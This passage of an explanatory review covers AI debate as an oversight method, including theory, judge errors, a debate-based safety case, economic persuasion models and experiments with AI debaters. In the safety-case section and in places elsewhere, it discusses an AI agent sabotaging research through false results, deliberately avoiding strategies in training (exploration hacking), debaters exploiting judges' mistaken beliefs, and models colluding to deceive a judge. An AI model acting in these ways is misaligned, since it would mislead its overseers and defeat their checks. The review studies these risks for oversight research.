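An honest Alice faces the same estimates, because Bob can't tell her hundred sound steps from a hundred that include a flawed one. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A chain that needs every step to hold fails this condition. If each of a hundred independent steps has a 99% chance of holding, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can satisfy the condition if most of them could be slightly doubtful without affecting the result.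 The protocol thus deals with obfuscation partly by excluding true claims whose only available proofs are long and fragile.

The theorem also requires that the claim break down, within a polynomial number of levels, into pieces the judge can verify, and that Bob give the best available response to Alice's strategy. Training may not produce such a Bob. When Guan and Hou trained a one-billion-parameter model in both roles, the players exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Much larger models might learn the game better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the strategies it describes.

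### When the judge makes mistakes

All these protocols save human effort by having the judge look at very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little. They count the bits, or single yes-or-no entries, that the judge has to read from the question and the debate. Suppose a problem can be solved by a circuit of s logic gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, which takes log₂ s bits, and then reads that gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

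log₂ s + 3,

or about 23 bits for a million gates.

They prove more generally that debate can efficiently decide exactly those problems for which the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge needs to read about 20. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and no one yet knows whether so few bits would be enough with real debaters. The number of bits is also a poor measure of the judge's time, since deciding whether a study is flawed takes much longer than reading a yes or a no.

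If the judge checks only one step and gets it wrong, the judge also gets the whole question wrong. The judge can manage random errors by repeating the check, but repetition doesn't help if the judge is convinced that 91 is prime. A debater trained to win has an incentive to look for such false beliefs.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a partial defence. Suppose people answer at most 1% of questions wrongly, but nobody knows which 1%. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. The protocol lets Bob choose up to 1% of all possible questions and replace the judge's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers Bob replaces, so she can't win by exploiting a few of the judge's errors.

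The difficulty is deciding which questions the 1% error rate should cover. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, while the debaters learn to ask strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. In the example of the primes, the judge is wrong about one number in a million, but a dishonest Alice will reach that number every time. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, so they could measure errors on those instead. They would still have to assume that the judge answers nearly all of them correctly.

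The defence may also be too strong. A commenter on the post pointed out that if Bob chooses his 1% after hearing the topic, he can use all of it on the few questions that matter to that debate. Alice might then be unable to defend a true statement.

Another possible remedy is to use several judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. They also predict that juries whose members share the same biases will still make the same errors. This account of their paper comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

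Diversity matters because seven judges who all make the same errors are no better than one. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time and a majority vote of seven 87%. But if a dishonest debater steers them to a question that each has only a 30% chance of getting right, those figures fall to 22% and 13%, so a larger jury makes the debater more likely to win. The jury has to contain enough people who don't share the error on the question the debater chooses.

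Carro and colleagues tested juries on claims about science and technology. After reading a debate, groups of people whose votes were weighted by confidence were right 65% of the time, compared with about 61% for individuals. Enlarging panels of AI judges from three to seven brought no reliable gain, and when all the members were copies of one model, majority voting kept any mistake that most of them shared. The debaters in these tests argued for assigned statements and weren't trained to find a jury's weak points, so the results show how juries do on average but not against a determined adversary.

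### What a safety case would still have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Developers would use debate to train the agent to be honest. The argument depends on four claims, and the theorems are relevant mainly to the second.

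- **The agent has become good at the debate game.** Training can only reward or punish arguments that the agent tries. A model might never try certain strategies, possibly on purpose, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues therefore need a guarantee that training explores widely enough. Irving and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2018: two debaters might both learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to the first one that starts lying again.
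- **Being good at the game means being mostly honest.** Here the developers need a protocol that handles obfuscated arguments, questions that satisfy its conditions, and judges whose errors the debaters can't exploit. They also need honesty to hold near optimal play, since no real model plays perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped that nearly optimal debaters would miss some arguments but not mislead the judge on purpose, and they admitted that they had no solid argument for this.
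- **The agent stays honest when it is in use.** New tasks can differ from the ones in training. The proposed answer is to keep training the agent on debates throughout its deployment.
- **The setting can tolerate some errors.** Training that continues during deployment corrects mistakes only after the agent has made them. Buhl and colleagues restrict the sketch to internal research by a system that is not extremely superhuman, and they assume that the surrounding computer security is good enough to keep the stakes low. A company can survive a few false results among thousands of experiments, but the same error rate would be unacceptable if one wrong answer could cause irreversible harm.

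## What economic models say about interested speakers

Economists usually model persuasion with speakers, such as sellers, lobbyists and lawyers, who care only about what the listener decides. In the theory of AI debate, an opponent protects the judge by exposing false steps, but in economic models a listener can also learn from what a speaker withholds. How well informed the listener ends up depends largely on whether the speakers dispute facts that the listener can verify or the meaning of known facts.

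### Sellers who can hide facts but not lie

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller can state the number, say something vague or say nothing, but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to the claim.

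Leaving a poor box unlabelled won't convince buyers for long that it is average. Suppose every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and buyers at first pay for 50 when a box has no label. Every seller with more than 50 apples then gains by stating the number. The boxes still unlabelled hold 25 apples on average, so buyers who notice this will pay for only 25. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples then start labelling their boxes, and the average falls again. It keeps falling until buyers take a missing label to mean an empty box.

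Economists call this unravelling. It works on vague claims too. If a seller says there are at least six apples, buyers can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. The seller therefore reveals everything, even with no competitor and no law requiring disclosure.

This works only if buyers are suspicious and know what the seller wants and has information about. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) ask whether competition among speakers can make up for a less capable listener. They find that competition may be unnecessary when the listener is sophisticated and well informed. When the listener is not, competition is generally not enough, though it can be if the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed.

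For example, a trusting buyer assumes that every unlabelled box holds 50 apples. A seller whose box holds 30 says nothing, and the buyer pays too much. Now suppose that a second trader has also counted the apples and wants the buyer to pay as little as possible. This trader will reveal the number if it is 30, and the seller will reveal it if it is 70. The buyer learns the number either way, without thinking about anyone's motives, because every mistake hurts one of the two people who can correct it.

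Ordinary competitors may share an interest in hiding some facts. Two apple sellers compete for customers, but if both know that this year's apples rot within a day, neither wants to say so. Debate between AI models avoids this problem by design, since one debater's win is the other's loss.

These results also depend on the listener being able to verify what the speakers disclose. If a label could carry any number, every seller would write 100 and an opponent would write zero. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. A doctor might have made an important contribution to the study of ulcers, but a patient could need four years of medical training to understand it, so whether a claim is verifiable depends partly on the listener.

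Buyers find it hard to verify how well a manufacturer built a car, but they can easily see whether it breaks down, so sellers can sometimes back their claims about quality with a warranty. Grossman shows that if buyers dislike risk, they can treat a seller who offers less than a full warranty as trying to mislead them.

Sanchirico's *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* drops the assumption that nobody can fake evidence. In his model, a person's fine depends on the evidence they present, and the cost of producing that evidence depends on how they behaved. Evidence that a guilty person could fake can still be useful if faking it costs enough. This is closer to Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But Sanchirico's aim is to deter bad behaviour, and he argues that finding the truth plays no direct part in that.

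### Lobbyists who choose what to investigate

Often a speaker doesn't have the facts yet and decides which ones to look for. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) describes lobbyists who commission reports for a politician. The politician wants to pass a climate bill only if the threat is serious. Whatever the truth is, environmental lobbyists want the bill passed and corporate lobbyists want it rejected.

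Suppose the politician thinks there is a 20% chance that the threat is serious and will vote for the bill if that rises to at least 50%. The environmental lobby can commission a report that always raises the alarm when the threat is serious, and does so a quarter of the time when it isn't. In 100 such cases, the report raises the alarm in all 20 serious ones and in 20 of the other 80. An alarm therefore means a 50% chance of a serious threat, so the politician votes yes in those 40 cases and is wrong in 20 of them. Without the report, the politician would have voted no every time and also been wrong in 20 cases. The lobby gains 40 votes, and the politician is wrong just as often as before.

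The corporate lobby can now do better by commissioning a second, conclusive report, because the bill would then pass in 20 cases instead of 40. Ravindran and Cui show that directly opposed speakers usually end up revealing the truth. Either side can reveal everything, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so each lobby would remove any uncertainty that helped the other. When there are only two possibilities, as here, the truth comes out in every equilibrium (a situation where no speaker gains by changing strategy alone) unless the speakers don't care what the politician believes.

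More speakers don't always bring more information, however. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) call the general effect of competition ambiguous, but they identify a condition under which competing speakers always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever their preferences. Roughly, if the group could produce a more informative outcome, each speaker must be able to produce it alone.

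An invented example shows what can go wrong without it. A drug works only if two laboratory tests give the same result, which happens half the time, and one result alone doesn't change those odds. A regulator will approve the drug only if it is at least 60% likely to work. A manufacturer that controls both tests will run them, because otherwise it has no chance of approval, and the regulator learns whether the drug works. Now suppose a rival company controls the second test. The rival wants the drug rejected, so it doesn't run its test. The regulator is left with a 50% chance that the drug works and rejects it.

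Ravindran and Cui also find that direct opposition can reduce information when the speakers have very few investigations to choose from. But their result still largely holds when each speaker has only one kind of study and can repeat it any number of times, as when a company chooses how many clinical trials to run. In Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, speakers can choose any investigation, see the results privately and then make verifiable statements about them. More competition tends to reveal more information in that setting too.

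Full disclosure is harder to reach when each speaker can investigate only its own proposal. According to *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each speaker then reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but reveals everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two speakers together revealed more than a single speaker did, and listeners earned more, but the speakers still did not reveal everything.

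### Persuaders who explain known facts

Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study speakers who add no facts. Each speaker proposes an explanation for data that everyone has already seen, and the listener adopts the one that makes the data most probable given the listener's earlier beliefs.

Suppose a coin lands heads three times and then tails three times. A truthful speaker says the coin is fair and the order is due to chance. A fair coin has a probability of (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, of producing this exact sequence. Another speaker says the coin was bound to land in exactly that order. This story gives the sequence a probability of 1, so it fits 64 times better than the truth, and the listener adopts it.

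The listener's mistake is to ignore that the speaker made up the story after seeing the flips. The speaker could have invented an equally perfect story for any of the 64 possible sequences. A more careful listener might start by giving the fair coin a 50% chance and dividing the other 50% equally among the 64 stories, so that each gets 1/128. After the flips, the fair coin has a weight of 1/2 × 1/64 = 1/128, and the only story that fits also has a weight of 1/128. The two are equally likely, so this listener still thinks there is a 50% chance that the coin is fair.

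Schwartzstein and Sunderam's listeners don't reason this way. They have no prior opinion about how plausible each story is, and they can't come up with their own. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) gives a reason people might depend on speakers for stories. It proves that finding a persuasive way to frame evidence is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. A listener can easily check whether a framing is persuasive, but a persuasive framing can still be false.

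The need to fit the data does limit what a speaker can achieve. By Bayes' rule,

new belief ≤ old belief / fit,

where fit is the probability that the adopted story gives to the data. A story that makes the data unsurprising can't also make them a reason to change one's mind much.

In one of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples, an investor called Pat believes that 20% of investment funds are good. He sees that a fund had high returns last year, which had a 35% chance on his usual view. If a broker told him that only good funds ever have high returns, he would reject the story, because high returns would then have only a 20% chance. Pat accepts only stories that give high returns at least a 35% chance, so the broker can raise his belief that the fund is good to at most 0.20/0.35, or 57%. Without the broker, his belief would be 43%. Pat invests if his belief reaches 50%, so the broker can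 still persuade him to invest.

### Why the truth may be a weak competitor

If a truthful speaker is present, a false story has to fit the data at least as well as the truth does. This is a weak requirement when the data are mostly random, because any particular outcome is then unlikely even under the true story. After six flips of a fair coin, a listener who is open to any story could go from 1% to 64% confidence in something false. More flips make this worse, since any particular sequence of 20 has a probability of about one in a million. Additional facts help only if they leave little room for interpretation.

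Schwartzstein and Sunderam work through the case of an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The true explanation is that the same chance of success applied to all five. An investor who initially considers every chance of success equally likely would predict the following for the sixth:

| What the investor hears | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| The true explanation alone | 57% |
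| The truth, and a claim that only the last three startups matter | 80% |
| The truth, and the most favourable story that fits as well | 99% |
| A truth-teller willing to use a false explanation, and an optimist | Up to 76% |
| An optimist and a pessimist | 50% |

The claim about the last three startups fits five times better than the truth, with a probability of 8.3% against 1.7%. The truth-teller in the fourth row wants the investor to reach the correct prediction of 57%, but not necessarily for the correct reason. One false explanation leads to 57% and fits 29 times better than the true one, which leaves the optimist much less room to persuade the investor otherwise. In this model, selection for persuasiveness can therefore favour a true conclusion supported by a false argument.

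When an optimist and a pessimist compete to persuade the investor, the investor ends up at 50%, the same prediction as before hearing about any of the startups. Whenever one speaker tells a story that moves the investor, the other can win with a story that fits the record better and moves the investor less. The competition ends with the story that these results were inevitable however good the entrepreneur was. That story fits the record perfectly and implies nothing about the future. The investor avoids the optimist's 99% but also learns nothing from the record. If the investor is open to only some stories, competition may cancel out only part of the evidence.

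Real listeners may be less naive than those in the model. Schwartzstein and Sunderam tried versions in which listeners demand a better fit from biased speakers, or average the stories instead of choosing one, and their main results stayed qualitatively the same.

Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory in *Narrative Persuasion* with people playing financial advisers and investors. Both saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that it had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success had changed at that point. Advisers gave investors a year for the change and the chances of success before and after it. Some advisers earned more for making investors optimistic, some for making them pessimistic and some for making them accurate.

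The better a story fitted the record, the more investors believed it, and biased advisers adjusted the details of their stories to improve the fit. When investors had to choose between an adviser's story and the true process, they chose the adviser's story 49% of the time. Advisers who faced a better-fitting rival story made less biased claims. None of three changes to the set-up brought the average investor closer to the truth. The experimenters controlled how well the rival stories fitted, so these results don't show whether two opposed advisers would cancel out the evidence as the theory predicts.

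### When speakers bring both facts and explanations

In *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), a speaker can point out new variables as well as explain how variables are connected. A sophisticated listener accepts a causal claim only if the data rule out every rival explanation that uses the variables the listener knows about. The speaker can't convince this listener that an effect is the cause, but can still pass off a coincidence of causes as an effect.

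Suppose an MBA has no effect on pay, but ability and social skills make people more likely both to get one and to earn more. A business school wants an employee to believe that the degree raises pay, so it draws attention to job experience, which does raise pay. Experience and MBAs are unrelated in the whole population but related among people with the same pay. If the employee considers only experience, MBAs and pay, the only causal explanation that fits is that experience and the degree both raise pay, so the school has persuaded the employee of something false using only true data.

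The employer tries to correct this by pointing out the role of ability. But among equally able people, those with MBAs still earn more because of their social skills, so the employee still thinks the degree helps. The employer has to reveal every common cause, and there could be many, whereas a speaker can often establish a causal link by revealing at most two well-chosen variables. This model gives more reason for hope than Schwartzstein and Sunderam's, because an opponent can refute a false story. But when one thing has no effect on another, an honest speaker may have to explain much more than a dishonest one.

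### Where an opponent should help most

These models predict that an opponent helps a judge most when the opponent can produce a fact that settles the dispute and that the judge can verify. They predict the least help when both sides accept the same facts but interpret them differently, which often happens on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Many disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest that rivals may then cancel out the evidence that is open to interpretation and leave the listener relying too heavily on the rest. For example, if a company's latest earnings are bad and its recent share prices contain good news that analysts can explain away, investors may become too pessimistic. A judge in an AI debate could similarly give too much weight to a verified quotation when the right answer depends on the story as a whole.

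## Experiments in which a judge hears AI debaters

Experiments with AI debaters largely fit the economists' prediction that an opponent helps most by producing facts the judge can verify. Debate has clearly helped judges who couldn't see a text the debaters could quote from, but it has helped much less reliably when everyone had the same information. In these experiments, researchers instruct models to argue and may keep only the most convincing of several drafts, but they don't train the models to win.

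### Early experiments with human speakers

Early tests used human debaters, partly to collect examples that models could later learn from. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a reading test based mostly on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Professional writers defended either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one in up to 500 characters, and picked one to three short excerpts as evidence. Judges then had 90 seconds to consult the story and choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the story, the excerpts and the arguments.

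The excerpts made judges more accurate, but the arguments added nothing. Judges who saw the excerpts alone did best.

The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the flaws in the misleading arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose correctly 75% of the time with excerpts alone and 72% after also reading the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

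In both experiments, the judges could search the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges. Most of their debaters came from New York University's debate team. The debaters could show the judge short excerpts that the software verified as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In a typical debate, they saw only about 4% of the story. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so the researchers estimated that even a perfect reader would score about 92.5%.

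The judges also stated how confident they were. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the session. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped immediately would score −1. The average score was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies with people, so judges in consultancies did worse on average than if they had said 50% and stopped immediately.

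When GPT-4 was the speaker, adding an opponent made no reliable difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, in which GPT-4 argued alone. When it defended a wrong answer, GPT-4 deceived judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. It also kept repeating the same quotations.

Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Michael and colleagues took this as evidence that skill has opposite effects in the two arrangements, although neither change was statistically significant by itself. The judges' mistakes gave some support to this view. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which should happen more often with better liars. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater overlooked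 important evidence, which should happen less often with better debaters. But a better dishonest debater might also find tricks that these students missed.

### Twenty debaters of different strength

Khan and colleagues used AI speakers to test the effect of skill. They also hid QuALITY stories from the judge. In each of three rounds, two copies of a model wrote up to 150 words each for opposing answers, without seeing the other's argument for that round. A consultant got 300 words per round, which kept the transcripts equally long. A tool compared every quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those.

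The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how much they optimized each model's arguments. They used two methods. In best-of-N, the debater wrote several drafts and a scorer picked the most persuasive. In the other, a second model wrote several criticisms of a draft, the scorer picked the most helpful, and the debater revised the draft accordingly. The scorer was GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. Like the judge, it couldn't see the story, so it favoured whatever would convince someone who hadn't read it. Best-of-N made debaters more persuasive than criticism did, but its gains levelled off at around 16 drafts.

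The table gives judge accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo was the speaker and the scorer kept the best of 16 drafts. The last column shows roughly what a judge could achieve by reading the story.

| Judge | No speaker | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

People who heard a debate did nearly as well as people who had read the story. Judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Their confidence also helped predict their accuracy. They were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

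To compare the debaters with one another, the researchers used Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. A player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's should win a fraction

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their games. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance each. If D is 100, the stronger player should win 64% of the time, and if D is 200, 76%.

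Each debater debated several others, and the researchers repeated each pair's debates with the answers swapped so that neither debater gained from having the easier side. They then chose the debater ratings that best fitted the judge's verdicts, which does not require knowing which answers are correct.

The researchers then used the answer key to give each debater two more ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending incorrect ones. The gap between these ratings is the truth advantage in Elo points. When two copies of a debater with a 100-point gap debate each other, the copy defending the correct answer wins 64% of the time and the other wins 36%, a truth advantage of 28 percentage points. With a 200-point gap, the win rates are 76% and 24%, a truth advantage of 52 percentage points. The model judge's 76% accuracy in the table therefore corresponds to a gap of about 200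 points.

Debaters with higher overall ratings had larger gaps. The judge was also more accurate on new questions when the copies of the same debater arguing about them had a higher rating. The ratings came only from the judge's approval, so in this setting selecting for persuasiveness favoured the truth. The pattern also held for judge models that had not helped choose the drafts.

A debater's rating depended more on its language model than on how much the researchers had optimized its arguments, so some of the pattern may reflect general ability, such as understanding the story better. But the pattern also appeared within two models, among versions that differed only in the number of drafts. Khan and colleagues measured it only with model judges, so human judges' 88% accuracy doesn't show that people become more accurate as debaters improve.

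### Why better consultants misled the judge

Optimizing a lone consultant instead lowered the judge's accuracy. With more drafts to choose from, consultants became more convincing overall, but those defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training explains this. Developers had already used human feedback to make the models helpful and honest, so the models defended correct answers well and wrong ones badly. Generating many drafts made it more likely that at least one would use a deceptive approach that the models otherwise seldom produced. Also, a consultant that already convinces the judge of most true claims can improve mainly on false ones.

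In a debate, the copy defending the true answer also improves, and it can respond to a misleading quotation with the passage that contradicts it. The human judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In consultancies, their most common mistake was failing to get the crucial quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In debates, they most often went wrong because the debater with the correct answer chose weak quotations.

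Another test suggests that the quotations mattered more than the reasoning around them. The researchers gave GPT-4-Turbo, as judge, the debaters' quotations, their arguments without quotations, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Adding arguments to the quotations made it less accurate because the debater with the wrong answer had more opportunity to mislead it. Parrish and colleagues' judges had also done best with excerpts and no arguments. Competition between the debaters therefore seems to have helped mainly by showing the judge the relevant passages. More persuasive debaters also used more verified quotations, and longer ones.

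Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on this verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. They also warn that their debaters may have been unusually honest. Models assigned a wrong answer sometimes conceded, which makes debate look better than it would with a determined liar. The researchers reduced these concessions by choosing plausible wrong answers and rewording the instructions.

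Some readers objected to the paper's title, which states as a general fact that debating with more persuasive models leads to more truthful answers. One suggested changing "leads" to "led", because the experiments had shown the effect only on one reading test, in which the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

### When the judge can see everything the debaters see

Kenton and colleagues ran nine tests to see how far the result extends. Three hid a text from the judge. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, and most of the judges were weaker models.

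When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, every judge except the weakest did better with a debate than alone. But no judge did as well with a debate as when it read the text itself.

Without a hidden text, debate helped judges little or not at all compared with answering alone. On the text-only questions, GPT-3.5 became slightly more accurate and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable change. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after hearing a debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues suspect that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro already knew whatever the debaters knew.

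Debate still beat consultancy in every kind of test. The researchers point out that consultancy is easy to beat, because a consultant who is assigned an answer argues for the wrong one half the time.

Greater persuasiveness also helped less than it had in the earlier experiment. Choosing the best of four drafts seemed to raise the debaters' Elo ratings but didn't significantly change the judge's accuracy. This is a mild form of optimization, however, and stronger optimization might have noticeably raised or lowered accuracy. Every debater was more persuasive when it argued for the correct answer. This advantage grew slightly with skill on the hidden-text questions but showed no clear trend on the others.

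Consultants who defended the answer they would have given anyway were right on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. The judge was about equally convinced whether they were right or wrong. A developer who used such a judge's verdicts as rewards would reinforce the consultants' mistakes.

When an opponent defended the other answer, the judge rejected far more of the wrong answers but also accepted fewer of the right ones. This can be worthwhile even if accuracy falls. Suppose a model gives 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. When a consultant argues for each answer unopposed, the judge accepts 90% of both kinds. With a debate, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls from about 77% to 75%, but the judge accepts only 8 wrong answers instead of about 14.

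| Arrangement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge accuracy | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 76 | 14 | 77% | 84% |
| Debate | 67 | 8 | 75% | 89% |

The judge is slightly less accurate with debate but approves only slightly more than half as many wrong answers. A developer who rewards approved answers might reasonably prefer debate, especially if approving a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

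### How judges and debaters improve

More capable models may be better judges as well as better debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the two abilities separately. They treated a debate as a contest between the judge and the debaters, gave each model an Elo rating for each role, and compared these ratings with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' answers.

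On a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, more capable models earned higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters. Engels and colleagues had expected the debater result, since two equally matched debaters pull the judge in opposite directions. They found similar patterns on QuALITY and on a logic test, but on a fourth set of questions neither rating changed much with capability. These results suggest that a judge's own ability matters more than the debaters'. They offer some reassurance that stronger debaters won't overwhelm a judge, but little reason to expect them to make the same judge more accurate.

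The researchers then calculated how well a chain of overseers would work, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the calculated chance that every step would succeed was 51.7% with debate and between 9% and 14% with three other contests, including one in which the overseer looks for hidden flaws in computer code. Even debate would fail almost half the time, which would not be good enough for dangerous systems. The calculation also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but two advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

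### A critic who is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps if no information is hidden from the judge. The experiments used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. One copy of a model proposed a solution, a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In a comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer defend its solution.

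They scored the judge by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores. The first combines the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts with the share of accepted solutions that are correct. The second does the same for incorrect solutions and rejections. Macro-F1 penalizes judges who always give the same verdict. If 60% of the solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 37.5%.

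The critic helped in three of the five speaker-judge pairings. The last column shows how often the judge had checked the solution itself when its verdict was correct.

| Task | Speakers / judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the solution: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
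| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

With simpler instructions for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, so the gains ranged from about 7 to 16 points. The gains came mainly from the judge catching more mistakes. In the three successful pairings, its false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

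Two conditions separated the successful pairings from the unsuccessful ones. First, the critic had to be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was alone. Critics in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that was not enough. Second, the judge had to test what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges tended to summarize the disagreement and did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

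Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether failing only one would have prevented a gain. Elasky and colleagues suggest measuring both before relying on a critic.

The critic's opening statement accounted for the whole gain, and further rounds of argument made no difference. In the successful pairings, the judge ended up within three points of the critic's own score. The experiment shows that an independent check by a better-informed critic can help a weak judge. But nobody had selected the critic's statements for persuasiveness or assigned the critic a false position, so the experiment provides little evidence about critics who have an incentive to win.

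### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges usually start with an opinion on public controversies, whereas they have little reason to prefer either answer to a question about a story they have never read. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge statements about COVID-19 that experts had checked against the scientific literature. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical of those views. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued either as two debaters or as a single consultant, in three rounds and with sources to cite.

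| Judges | Before → after debate | Before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The paper's abstract reports +15.2% for mainstream judges and +4.7% for sceptical ones, but these figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. The mainstream figure is large mainly because consultancy made those judges less accurate, while the sceptical figure is small enough to be due to chance.

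The consultant didn't help because it talked judges out of some of what they already knew. Judges accepted its position in about 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong, a truth advantage of about 21 points. Accuracy still fell slightly, because when the consultant argued against a judge who was initially right, the judge switched to the wrong answer about half the time. In debates, judges were 70.1% accurate, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 40 points.

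Judges were overconfident in both arrangements. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse.

Carro and colleagues ran a stricter test of starting beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. The speakers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 people took part across five experiments.

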